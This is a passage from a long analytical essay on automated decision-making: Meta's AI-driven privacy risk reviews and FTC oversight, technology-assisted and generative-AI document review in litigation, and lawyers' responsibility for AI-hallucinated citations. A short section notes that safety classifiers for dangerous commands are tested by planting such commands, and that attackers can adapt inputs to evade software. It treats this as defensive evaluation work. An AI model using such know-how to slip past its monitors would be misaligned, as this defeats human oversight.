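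How far this applies depends on the system's design, which Meta has described only in outline. If people write the rules, as Sherman says, past approvals need not set the standard. But written rules mostly cover risks that somebody has already thought of, so new harms remain a problem. EPIC's claim that AI cannot identify new risks at all seems too strong. Intercom's AI code reviewer, for instance, found a contradiction that the company's engineers had missed. Nobody outside Meta knows whether its system can do something comparable for social harms.

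### The team under review supplies the facts

The instant decision depends on the product team's answers, and it can be wrong even when those answers are true. In the nearby-friends example, the questionnaire might ask whether the feature collects new location data. The team could truthfully answer no, because Instagram already has the data. The new risk comes from showing it to other people. A human reviewer could ask a question that isn't on the form, though a hurried reviewer might not.

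The product team also has reasons not to volunteer problems. Krieger pointed out that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Allyn and Bond reported that Meta does judge them partly on how quickly they launch products. The same team confirms at the end that it has met the requirements. The FTC order forbids the outside assessor from relying primarily on management's assertions, but an individual launch may depend largely on the product team's assertions.

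Software could check whether teams keep their promises better than human review did. If a team promises to delete locations after a day, a program can look for the deletion in the code and test it again after release, where a human assessor might have believed the promise. Protti mentions scanning for "coding gaps" and monitoring products as they change, which could include such checks. They would help much less with the former partner, because it isn't possible to tell from the code what users will do with a feature.

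### Sorting launches by risk

Automating only low-risk decisions requires a person or program to decide first which ones are low-risk. Mistakes at that step are easy to overlook because nobody looks at the case again.

Suppose that 1,500 of 30,000 proposals in a year carry a serious risk, and that the sorting step sends 3,000 proposals to people, including 1,350 (90%) of the serious ones. The other 27,000 get an automated decision, and 150 of those are seriously risky. Meta could then correctly say that more than 99% of its automated decisions were low-risk, even though about three seriously risky launches a week went ahead without any independent person having considered them.

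Risks can also build up across launches. One update might make teenagers' accounts easier to find, and another, months later, might let people message any account they can find. Each could look minor on its own form. Human reviewers can also miss the combination, especially if different people handle the two updates, but a reviewer who handled the first might remember it.

Meta could rely less on sorting by sending whole categories to people regardless of the apparent risk, as Rewind does with security-sensitive code. The order's examples of material risk would be a natural starting list. This would require many more human reviews, some of them for trivial changes. Meta apparently decided against such a blanket rule for products used by minors, since Sherman included youth protection among the first areas for the new process.

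### Who can object to a launch

A former Meta executive told NPR that the change meant more launches with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition". Human reviewers' opposition is valuable apart from the accuracy of their reviews. An automated system can impose a requirement, but if a manager loosens the rule behind it, the system will apply the looser rule. A human reviewer can refuse to approve a launch, take the matter to a senior executive or contact a regulator. EPIC suspects that Meta finds it convenient to lose such reviewers, though its analysis offers no direct evidence of that motive.

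The FTC order gives internal objections some practical force, because Meta must keep documents that "contradict, qualify, or call into question" its compliance, and the FTC may interview any employee who agrees to talk. An investigator would want documents such as a reviewer's email warning that a feature breaks a privacy promise. An automated review also leaves a record, possibly a more complete one, but that record covers only the risks the system recognised.

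But objecting often doesn't work. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji cite employees' accounts that Zuckerberg largely ignored staff who opposed letting minors use chatbots designed for romantic role-play. Those employees didn't stop the product, although their accounts later helped the public learn what Meta had known. Some of the staff who now criticise automation also have jobs at stake. They may still be right, but their warnings don't prove that the new reviews are worse than the old ones.

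### What an audit would have to publish

Meta doesn't appear to have published an error rate for its automated risk reviews or for the human reviews they replaced. Protti claimed "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" in his 2025 memo and described the results as clear in his 2026 account, but published no figures with either claim. Meta also hasn't released the results of the audits it mentioned to NPR.

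Meta has said more about content moderation, where the software judges users' posts instead of Meta's own products. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, quotes a spokesperson who said that newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and caught 10% more violations. Employees told the newspaper that the tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English. The 13% is hard to interpret without people's error rate, since it could mean a fall from 10% to 8.7% or from 1% to 0.87%. Moderation is easier to measure than product review because several people can judge the same post, while the harm from a bad launch may take years to appear.

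A useful audit of risk review would first report how many launches were cleared by software and how many by people, broken down by subject, and how often each route led to changes or a refusal. Experts would then reassess a random sample from both routes without knowing the original decisions. The audit would publish how often the experts would have stopped or changed a launch, and how serious the missed risks were. The sample would have to be large, because even if experts rechecked 500 of the 27,000 automated decisions in the example above and found nothing wrong, about 160 risky launches a year could still be getting through.

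The auditors would also need to compare the questionnaires with the products Meta released. Otherwise, the experts would work from the same incomplete description as the software and probably reach the same wrong answer.

The FTC's outside assessor could do much of this, and must separately assess any safeguard that Meta changes partway through a two-year period. But the order requires Meta only to send the assessments to the FTC, not to publish them. The first assessment to cover the new process for a full period may not exist yet. If Meta took all the time allowed to set up its privacy programme in 2020, the current period ends around April 2027.

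A youth safety settlement that a court approved in August 2026 provides for more public disclosure. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*, a law firm's summary, reports that an independent auditor will issue public executive summaries of Meta's compliance. The audit covers measures such as age checks and time limits for teenagers, not automated risk review, but public summaries would suit that too. EPIC wants companies to publish the actual risk assessments. That would let outsiders look for missed risks directly, although Meta would presumably object to revealing product plans and security weaknesses.

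### Action by regulators

By December 2026, no regulator appears to have taken public action against Meta for automating its reviews. Under its previous chair, Lina Khan, the FTC drafted further changes to its order against Meta in *Proposed Decision and Order*. The FTC's docket page, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), lists a decision on the agency's authority to make such changes. Federal policy has since moved in the other direction. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the government, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to review orders that unduly burden AI innovation, and that in December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing company. Nothing similar appears to have happened to Meta's order.

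In June 2025, a group of charities and experts wrote to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, about automated risk assessments. In their letter, the Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025), they asked Ofcom to declare that assessments produced wholly or mainly by automation would not normally be "suitable and sufficient", as the Act requires. The signatories included Arturo Bejar, a former head of integrity work at Meta. They applied the 90% figure to the assessments that UK law requires, but the leaked documents described Meta's internal product reviews, which may be different.

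Meta again denied using AI to make decisions about risk (Figueiredo, 2025, *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions after UK groups raise concern*). Ofcom said the staff who completed, reviewed and approved an assessment must sign it. This is closer to human sign-off than the FTC's requirements for individual reviews. But it may still allow a lot of automation, because staff could sign an assessment that software had largely written.

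In 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had properly assessed the risks of Instants, an Instagram feature for disappearing content, before launching it that May. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It hasn't yet decided whether Meta broke the law, and it didn't mention automation in its announcement. The investigation could still reveal how Meta reviewed the feature and whether anyone raised concerns.

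In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceptive statements about privacy, misinformation and other subjects, according to Hunton's *Meta Ordered to Pay New Mexico $25 Billion Fine*. Meta says it will appeal. The case bears on the FTC's approach, which depends on executives and companies fearing the consequences of a false promise, though it wasn't about launch reviews. The Los Angeles Times' *A judge just gave us 25 billion reasons why Meta's privacy promises* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that earlier penalties and consent agreements had not deterred Meta from deceptive practices, and notes that the $5 billion penalty of 2019 equalled about a month of the company's revenue at the time. However, most of the post-2019 statements the jury considered were about hate speech, misinformation and violence, which Zuckerberg's certifications to the FTC don't cover.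 The ruling is therefore weak evidence about whether those certifications have made Meta more careful with personal data.

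## Documents classified by machine in litigation

When software sorts documents for a lawsuit, lawyers routinely estimate its error rate by reviewing a random sample of the documents it discarded and working out how many relevant ones it missed. Meta has published no error rate for its automated reviews.

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, a process called discovery. A company that receives a demand must search its files and hand over the relevant documents, including those that damage its case. Lawyers call a document that matches the demand "responsive", which for most purposes means relevant.

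Large companies hold too many documents for people to read. Quimbee's case summary *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* describes a discrimination suit in which an advertising group had over three million potentially relevant items. At one item a minute, a lawyer working eight hours a day would need about 25 years to read them. Baron, who had run a huge search of White House email, concluded that his agency couldn't have read even 1% of a collection ten times the size of that one. Keyword searches reduce the number of documents to read, but a search for "defect" won't find an email that says only "it happened again".

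### How technology-assisted review works

Technology-assisted review (TAR) uses software to extend lawyers' judgments about some documents to the rest. Suppose a driver sues over faulty brakes and the manufacturer has a million documents. Its lawyers read a few thousand of them and label each as relevant or irrelevant. A model learns from the labels and ranks the remaining documents, putting a memo about brake tests near the top and a lunch invitation near the bottom. The lawyers then choose a cutoff in the ranking, planning not to review or hand over anything below it. To check the cutoff, they read a random sample of the documents below it. If the sample contains too many relevant documents, they move the cutoff down or give the model more examples.

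A later version, continuous active learning, combines the labelling and the ranking. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes how a lawyer starts with a short query or a single relevant document. The model then keeps showing reviewers the documents most likely to be relevant and learns from each answer, until they have reviewed substantially all the relevant ones.

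In some TAR projects, people read every document the model selects and can reject it. In others, the company hands over whatever the model selects, except documents it has a right to withhold. Either way, nobody reads most of the documents below the stopping point, so the decision to leave out each unread document is fully automated.

### Precision, recall and elusion

Precision is the share of documents marked relevant that really are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the process finds, so it equals 1 minus the miss rate. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

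In an invented example, software marks 150,000 of 1,000,000 documents as relevant with 80% precision, so it has found 120,000 relevant documents. Lawyers read a random sample of 2,400 of the 850,000 documents it discarded and find 24 relevant ones.

- Elusion is 24 ÷ 2,400, or 1%.
- The software missed about 1% of 850,000, or 8,500 documents.
- Recall is 120,000 ÷ 128,500, or about 93%.

Another sample of the same size might have contained 18 relevant documents, or 31. Allowing for this, the true elusion rate is probably between 0.64% and 1.48%, which puts recall between about 90% and 96%. Uncertainty about the 80% precision would widen that range. Even 90% is above the 70% to 80% recall that has generally counted as defensible, according to *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, an episode of discovery lawyer Kelly Twigger's podcast *Meet and Confer*.

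A low elusion rate does not mean that recall is high. If 10,000 of a million documents were relevant, a program that discarded everything would have an elusion rate of 1% and a recall of zero.

### The 2011 comparison with manual review

The best-known early evidence for TAR is Grossman and Cormack's 2011 paper, *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*. They used results from the 2009 legal exercise at TREC, a series of public tests of search technology. Teams searched 569,034 emails for documents that matched mock legal demands. Law students and contract lawyers judged samples of the emails, and a second round settled disputed judgments. Grossman and Cormack compared two teams that used TAR with what these assessors would have achieved by reviewing the whole collection manually, and found that the teams did better.

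The task was hard because relevant emails were rare, making up 0.3% to 1.5% of the collection, depending on the demand. In a later paper, *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) report that precision ranged from about 67% (with recall of about 87%) to about 88% (with recall of about 69%).

The results of two successful teams out of eleven in a research exercise show that TAR can beat manual review, as the paper's title says, but not that it usually does. Nobody reviewed all 569,034 emails by hand, so the manual result is a projection from samples. The temporary assessors may also have worked less carefully than a supervised team answerable to a client and a judge.

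Durusau (2011), in *The Information Explosion and a Great Article by Grossman and Cormack*, read the study as evidence for making human reviewers more effective, since people still did the review with help from technology. This seems right, because the study supports letting software choose what people read, a weaker claim than saying software can replace them.

### How the courts came to accept it

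Three opinions by Andrew Peck, a New York magistrate judge, set out the terms on which US courts accepted TAR. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, Peck (2012) declared computer-assisted review "judicially-approved for use in appropriate cases" and required lawyers to design a suitable process and test its quality. Citing a 2011 study by Grossman and Cormack, he said the goal was higher recall and precision than another method would give, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case (reproduced in Grossman and Cormack, *Selected Court Citations*), so TAR did not have to find every relevant document.

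Three years later, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, Peck (2015) considered it "black letter law" (settled law) that courts would permit TAR when the party producing the documents wanted to use it. He left open how much that party had to reveal about the examples used to train the model. The parties had already agreed to share many of them (*Magistrate Judge Peck Addresses TAR, Provides Insight on Important Issues*, 2015).

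In the third case, a woman suing New York City wanted the court to make the city use TAR instead of keyword searches. The city objected to the cost and doubted that the two sides could cooperate well enough to train the model, according to *A Responding Party Cannot be Forced to Use Technology Assisted Review* (2016). In *Hyles v. City of New York et al*, Peck (2016) wanted the city to use TAR but refused to force it to. He thought that declining to use TAR might one day be unreasonable, but was not yet.

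The party that has the documents largely decides whether a human or a machine reviews them. It usually knows its own files best, but it may also benefit if a damaging document is never found.

### What the lawyer's signature covers

Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign the response to a demand for documents, certifying that a reasonable inquiry supports it. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* explains that the rule has never required the lawyer to read every document. When software does most of the reading, whether the inquiry was reasonable depends on how the lawyers instructed the software, how they sampled its results and what records they kept.

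In the brake example, a lawyer could properly sign even though the software missed about 8,500 documents. A lawyer who skipped the sampling and assumed the software worked would have a much weaker basis for signing, even if the software happened to find everything. The lawyer is vouching for the process when signing, whereas a lawyer who signs a brief has to check each citation.

Zuckerberg's certifications to the FTC also cover a process rather than individual decisions, but in discovery an opponent has a strong interest in finding what the process missed. If a witness mentions a report that the company never handed over, the opponent can ask the judge to order another search.

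### Why privileged documents get closer review

A company can withhold privileged documents, such as confidential requests for legal advice. Handing one over by mistake is usually worse than missing one relevant document among thousands. The other side may learn the company's legal strategy, and the company may lose the right to keep the document, and sometimes related ones, out of the case.

Privilege is also hard to recognise from the text alone. An email to a company lawyer might ask for legal advice or for help with a sales plan, and copying in an outsider can destroy the protection. Legal teams therefore often search for lawyers' names and have people read the results, even when software has judged which documents are relevant.

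Under Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can order that handing over a privileged document in a case doesn't give up the privilege, either in that case or in other federal and state proceedings. If a car manufacturer being sued over its brakes accidentally sends the other side its lawyer's assessment of the claims, such an order allows it to ask for the document back and prevent its use as evidence, without having to prove that it had been careful.

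The order gives only partial protection, because nobody can make the opposing lawyers forget what they read. A company with an order might reasonably let software make more of the privilege decisions, while still having people review the most sensitive files.

### Generative AI and the LinkedIn order

A generative AI review tool needs no labelled examples. Lawyers write a prompt describing what counts as relevant and ideally test it on documents that people have already reviewed. A large language model then reads each document and gives a recommendation, with reasons and quotations from the text. Relativity aiR, a widely discussed product of this kind, came up in a court order that tested how judges would treat such tools.

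In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accuse the company of monopolising professional networking. LinkedIn used 25 keyword searches to reduce its files to 204,444 documents. It told the plaintiffs that aiR would make the final decisions on relevance and that people would check samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid the keyword searches and to require LinkedIn to run aiR on all the files of 19 employees and disclose its elusion estimates, error rates and number of human reviewers.

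Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests on July 1, 2026. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and the plaintiffs hadn't shown that any keyword search was too narrow. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her reasoning on the error rates. Courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", or requests for information about how the other side searched, unless the requesting party shows a specific deficiency in what the other side produced.

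DLA Piper (2026), the law firm where Peck now works, points out that the court classed aiR as a form of TAR, which suggests that judges may apply existing rules to generative AI. According to ComplexDiscovery, Peck and a colleague call the order the first federal decision to accept generative AI making final relevance decisions. The order is weak authority for that practice because the plaintiffs never challenged the arrangement and the order doesn't bind other courts.

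The ruling on error rates also puts the plaintiffs in a difficult position, because they need evidence of a gap to get the elusion figures, which are some of the best evidence of one. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (New York Law Journal, 2026) argues that LinkedIn's process, including its sampling, made the review defensible. But the judge didn't require LinkedIn to disclose the sampling results, and even a good validation method protects the other side only if somebody acts on a bad result.

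Other courts may require more. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* describes earlier TAR decisions as split on disclosure, and cites one that let a party see a random sample of training documents that reviewers had marked irrelevant. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* reports a similar check on human decisions. In June 2025, a court handling sexual assault claims against Uber let the company sample the plaintiffs' social media posts to test their lawyers' relevance decisions. In England, the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined in December 2025 to require or forbid AI-assisted review in a case against Meta. ComplexDiscovery interprets that decision as accepting AI only to assist human reviewers.

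### The terms agreed in the Cerebras case

Less than a week after the LinkedIn order, the parties in another Californian case agreed to much stricter terms. Authors are suing Cerebras Systems, a chip company, over claims that it trained language models on pirated books. The court order recording their agreement sets these conditions for either side's use of AI to select documents, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) and the episode of Meet and Confer with Kelly Twigger:

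- The party discloses its prompts, and any changes to them within three business days. It may withhold a proprietary prompt but must let the opposing lawyers inspect it.
- People confirm decisions about privilege and check for invented content and misclassified documents.
- The party samples what the AI discarded, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, which takes about 2,400 documents.
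- If elusion exceeds 3%, the parties must meet and correct the problem.

Twigger notes that the federal rules require none of this, and suspects the lawyers wanted to avoid fighting over each question separately. Under the order, lawyers also remain responsible for the accuracy and completeness of what they hand over.

The 3% limit is less strict than it looks. In the invented example, 3% elusion would mean 25,500 missed documents and recall of about 82%. In the 2009 TREC exercise, at most 1.5% of emails were relevant to any one demand, so a program that discarded everything would have met the limit. The Cerebras order guards against this by also requiring the parties to report recall and the overall share of relevant documents.

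It also has rules for combining methods, because each method can miss relevant documents. If keyword searches keep 80% of the relevant documents and AI finds 90% of those, overall recall is only 72%. A sample of what the AI discarded would not reveal the larger loss, because the keyword searches had already removed those documents.

The human check on privilege may have a similar gap. If people review only the documents that AI has marked as privileged, they will catch files that the company was about to withhold wrongly. They will miss the more dangerous mistake, a privileged email that the AI failed to mark, unless someone also checks the outgoing documents.

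### Generative AI against a human review team

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a test on 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid industry. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that one review used Relativity's generative tool, aiR, and the other used a 24-person team with an older Relativity tool that learns from labels. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant, and both reviews were scored against those judgments. The generative tool had 88% recall and 29% precision, while the older tool and the human team had 64% recall and 39% precision.

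Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and argued that the two recall figures measure different tasks. The team could reject documents that the older tool had selected, but nobody could reject the generative tool's selections. They recalculated recall for both tools with and without this human check.

| | Generative AI tool | Older learning tool |
|---|---|---|
| A document counts only if a person also accepts it | 59.5% | 64% |
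| Every document the tool selects counts | 88% | 97.2% |

The published comparison was between the 88% and the 64%. On the same task, the older tool has higher recall in both rows, but its 97.2% recall is misleading because it selected 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection, and only about 9% of them were relevant. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that using it this way would probably cost too much. Their stronger evidence is that another established method, trained on 2,000 labels from the human team, roughly matched the generative tool.

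For both tools, requiring a person's agreement cut recall by about 30 percentage points. The human reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no tool could have achieved high recall when they made the final decision. They also removed many irrelevant documents. A company might want that to avoid handing over private files unnecessarily, but the other side would lose relevant evidence.

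It is less certain that the reviewers were wrong. The expert and the human team agreed on only 32% of the documents that either considered relevant, compared with 42% for the expert and the generative tool on its stricter setting. Earlier studies found agreement of 16% to 35% between professional reviewers, and even the same expert judging the same documents at different times agreed with himself on only 60% to 81%. Recall therefore depends partly on whose judgment counts as correct, and another expert might have given both reviews different scores.

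The sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the generative tool's true recall could be anywhere from 78% to 94%. The test also covered a single dispute, which received heavy press coverage, so the language model may have learned about it in training. Redgrave hasn't published its prompts. Its lead author, Keeling, presented the results in *Results Are In* on the website of Relativity, which sells both tools, and Cormack and Grossman developed the methods they recommend. But Redgrave gave its critics the data, which let them check the claim. Keeling has also conceded, in Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field*, that generative AI wasn't yet an adequate full substitute for human review.

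### What a random sample can't find

Sampling works fairly well here because document review consists of many similar decisions, and a person can check each one by rereading the document. The reviewer doesn't have to wait years for an outcome, as with a product launch. Documents that were wrongly excluded still exist, so the company can hand them over later. The emails are already written, so the people who wrote them can't adapt them to get past the software, whereas an attacker can adapt a command. And because the law requires a reasonable search, an average error rate is useful.

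An average is much less useful when a few documents matter far more than the rest. Suppose that ten of the 850,000 discarded documents show that executives knew the brakes would fail. A random sample of 2,400 has about a 3% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the lawyers would need to read about 220,000 documents. The company could truthfully report 93% recall even if it had left out all ten documents, which would decide the case.

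The most damaging documents may also be easier to miss than ordinary ones. People discussing something improper tend to avoid the obvious words, so a prompt or a set of examples based on ordinary emails may not cover what they write. Lawyers can partly compensate by testing whether the software finds documents they already know are important, or by reading everything that certain people wrote in a critical week. Both methods require someone to know already which documents, people or dates matter.

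The same difficulty applies to dangerous commands. Anthropic planted such commands in its tester study. Planting gives a better estimate of a classifier's miss rate than random sampling would, but only for the kinds of danger somebody thought to plant.

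## Court filings: when a lawyer signs what an AI wrote

A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for what it says about the law, as well as for how the research was done. A single invented case breaches that duty, even if the rest of the brief is accurate. Courts around the world have issued more than 2,000 decisions about material that AI invented, and more than 800 of them involve lawyers.

### What the signature certifies

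Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, at least one lawyer in a case must sign every pleading, motion and other paper. People without a lawyer sign for themselves. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly signs it.

Anyone who presents a paper to a court certifies, among other things, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the paper's legal claims. Crushendo's *Rule 11* reproduces the standard, which is the person's best "knowledge, information, and belief, formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who reads a case carefully has probably met that standard even if the judge rejects their interpretation, but one who never opened the case has little basis for any belief about it.

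Courts have been fairly specific about what lawyers must check before signing a filing. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a Brooklyn federal judge held in October 2026 that lawyers must "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities" they cite, according to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026). The defence lawyer had cited cases found by an AI tool without checking them, and one didn't exist. The judge found a violation but imposed no penalty, because Rule 11 leaves sanctions to the judge's discretion.

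The duty can't pass to a tool because the rule places it on the lawyer or the unrepresented party. A lawyer can have a paralegal or a program do the checking, but is still responsible for the result. In *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations*, a lawyer whose AI-generated motion cited a made-up case argued that the judge's standing order on AI hadn't clearly required "human verification only". The judge replied that handing the work to AI doesn't release a lawyer from these duties (The Volokh Conspiracy, *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's*, 2026).

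### How much checking the guidance asks for

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main US lawyers' organisation, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI (GAI) in July 2024. The ABA asks lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and can't do. Managers must set clear policies on permitted uses and supervise the people who work for them. Lawyers must also independently verify AI output to an appropriate degree, which "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", according to a passage of the opinion quoted by Vaquill AI, a legal data company.

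The flexible standard makes sense for much of a lawyer's work. If a lawyer uses a rough AI summary of old letters only to decide what to read first, it needs less checking than a case cited to a judge. For court filings, however, rulings like *Mercante* require the lawyer to read every authority, whatever tool found it.

Courts disagree about whether to add special rules for AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to Florida's court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit federal appeals court considered an AI certification rule but declined to adopt it. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm it had sanctioned. It also told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court immediately and disclose the error's source.

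The English barrister Matthew Lee states the basic duty in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*: an authority "must exist and it must say what you claim it says". A recent English case shows why rules aimed at particular AI products could miss some errors. A senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, where two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an ordinary internet search, according to an extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

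### From *Mata* to 2,334 decisions

*Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, made the problem famous. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

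Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations in April 2025. It held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus a few in which a party's AI use remained unconfirmed. An opponent's accusation isn't enough to add a case, and an entry doesn't mean that the court punished anyone.

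Most entries involve people representing themselves. On October 12, Vaquill AI counted 885 such entries in the United States and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Recent worldwide figures suggest that the number of cases has started to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he largely credits better AI models. The decline might be smaller than it looks, because the database takes time to fill. It held 690 cases on December 16, 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Subtracting the 2026 cases from the latest total leaves 944 from before 2026. If Charlotin assigns cases to quarters by the date of the decision, about 250 of those were added after December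 16, and probably fewer than 80 of them were decided in the last two weeks of the year. The third-quarter count would need to grow by only 23% to match the first quarter's current count.

Nobody knows how many filings were AI-assisted, so neither the rise nor the fall in recorded cases gives an error rate. If the number of AI-assisted filings doubled while recorded cases fell by 19%, the recorded rate per filing fell by nearly 60%. But if errors also became harder to notice, the true rate may have fallen much less, or not at all. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases "all things considered". Lee's separate UK collection reached 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed entries in October. He writes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that he was wrong to expect better technology to have mostly solved the problem by now.

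### Checks that failed

In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious US law firms, filed an emergency motion with AI-hallucinated material in a New York bankruptcy court. The firm had policies and training on AI use, and a separate procedure for reviewing citations. Opposing lawyers found the errors. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the firm, in its apology to the judge, said its lawyers hadn't followed the AI policies and its citation review had missed the errors. The failure of the citation review was more important, because the review should have caught a false citation whether or not anyone had used AI.

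*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case in which the partner who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He drafted and condensed the arguments with help from an AI search tool he was piloting, then left citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The brief contained invented quotations and misdescribed real cases. When the other side pointed this out, the partner still didn't read the cases. He filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions.

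Extra signatures didn't prevent false citations in a Kansas patent case. Five lawyers signed two briefs containing them, and none had checked the citations. According to National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations*, the lead author had used ChatGPT for the first time while under personal stress and never got round to checking. His partners hadn't read the brief. An associate read it and made a few changes, but nobody had assigned the associate to check the citations. The local lawyer reviewed it briefly and relied on the others.

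Using AI to check AI failed in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*. The defence lawyer ran a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited didn't exist. He also filed a false citation in his reply to the court's questions about the brief, and another in a later filing. The judge eventually entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October 2026 she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

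These cases can't be used to estimate how often review fails, because the database doesn't include briefs whose errors someone caught before filing. But they do show that a firm can't assume anyone followed a procedure just because it exists. A useful record would list who opened each case and which page supports the point, because that is harder to fill in without reading the cases than a box marked "citations checked".

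### Who answers for the errors

The signature did little to stop these mistakes, but it made responsibility much easier to assign. After the Kiro incident, Amazon and its employees disagreed over whether to blame the user or the AI. Judges dealing with false citations don't have to settle that question. According to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney’s AI Mistakes* (2025), a Texas judge told a lawyer who blamed AI for bogus quotations, "I'm pinning my sanctions on your signature".

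Blaming the signing lawyer seems fairer than blaming a person who only monitors a fast automated system, because the lawyer can usually open the cited cases, delay the filing or remove a doubtful argument. In *Bunce*, the judge noted that the lawyer would have been given more time if he had asked. The case for blaming a local lawyer who gets a finished brief just before the deadline seems weaker. In a Delaware federal case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility (Keckley, 2026, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

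The firm's share of the responsibility is harder to settle. In *Leiske*, the court ordered the partner to pay $2,500 but didn't penalise his firm. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) attributes this to the firm's clear AI policy. Sparing firms that have good policies encourages others to write them. It could also give firms less reason to check whether their partners follow the policy, although violations would still hurt a firm's reputation.

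A signature on a court filing identifies someone even when that person did nothing to prepare or check it. In the *LiveVideo* litigation in New York, a lawyer let other people use his electronic filing account to submit papers that he hadn't written, reviewed or authorised, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*. The court could still hold him responsible for them.

### Whether sanctions deter

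In Vaquill AI's count, 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. Among the 158 entries with a dollar figure, which can include the opponent's legal fees, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. Suppose checking a brief takes three hours that a lawyer could otherwise bill at $400 an hour. If a $3,000 penalty were the only risk, the lawyer would on average make more money by skipping the check unless the chance of being penalised exceeded 40%. In practice, lawyers also risk their reputation, their client's case and sometimes their licence, so the typical fine understates the deterrent.

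AI use has grown along with the number of cases since 2023, so the rise in cases doesn't prove that sanctions failed. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Without the well-publicised fines, there might have been many more false citations. But fines only deter people who know they are taking a risk. The Kansas lawyer said he hadn't known, and many people representing themselves probably don't either. Even knowing isn't always enough, since the lawyer in *Bunce* had, by his own account, already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions.

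Courts have tried to encourage lawyers to be honest about errors by linking the penalty to how they respond. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and told her it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a reason to report mistakes they find, but it doesn't help with mistakes that nobody finds.

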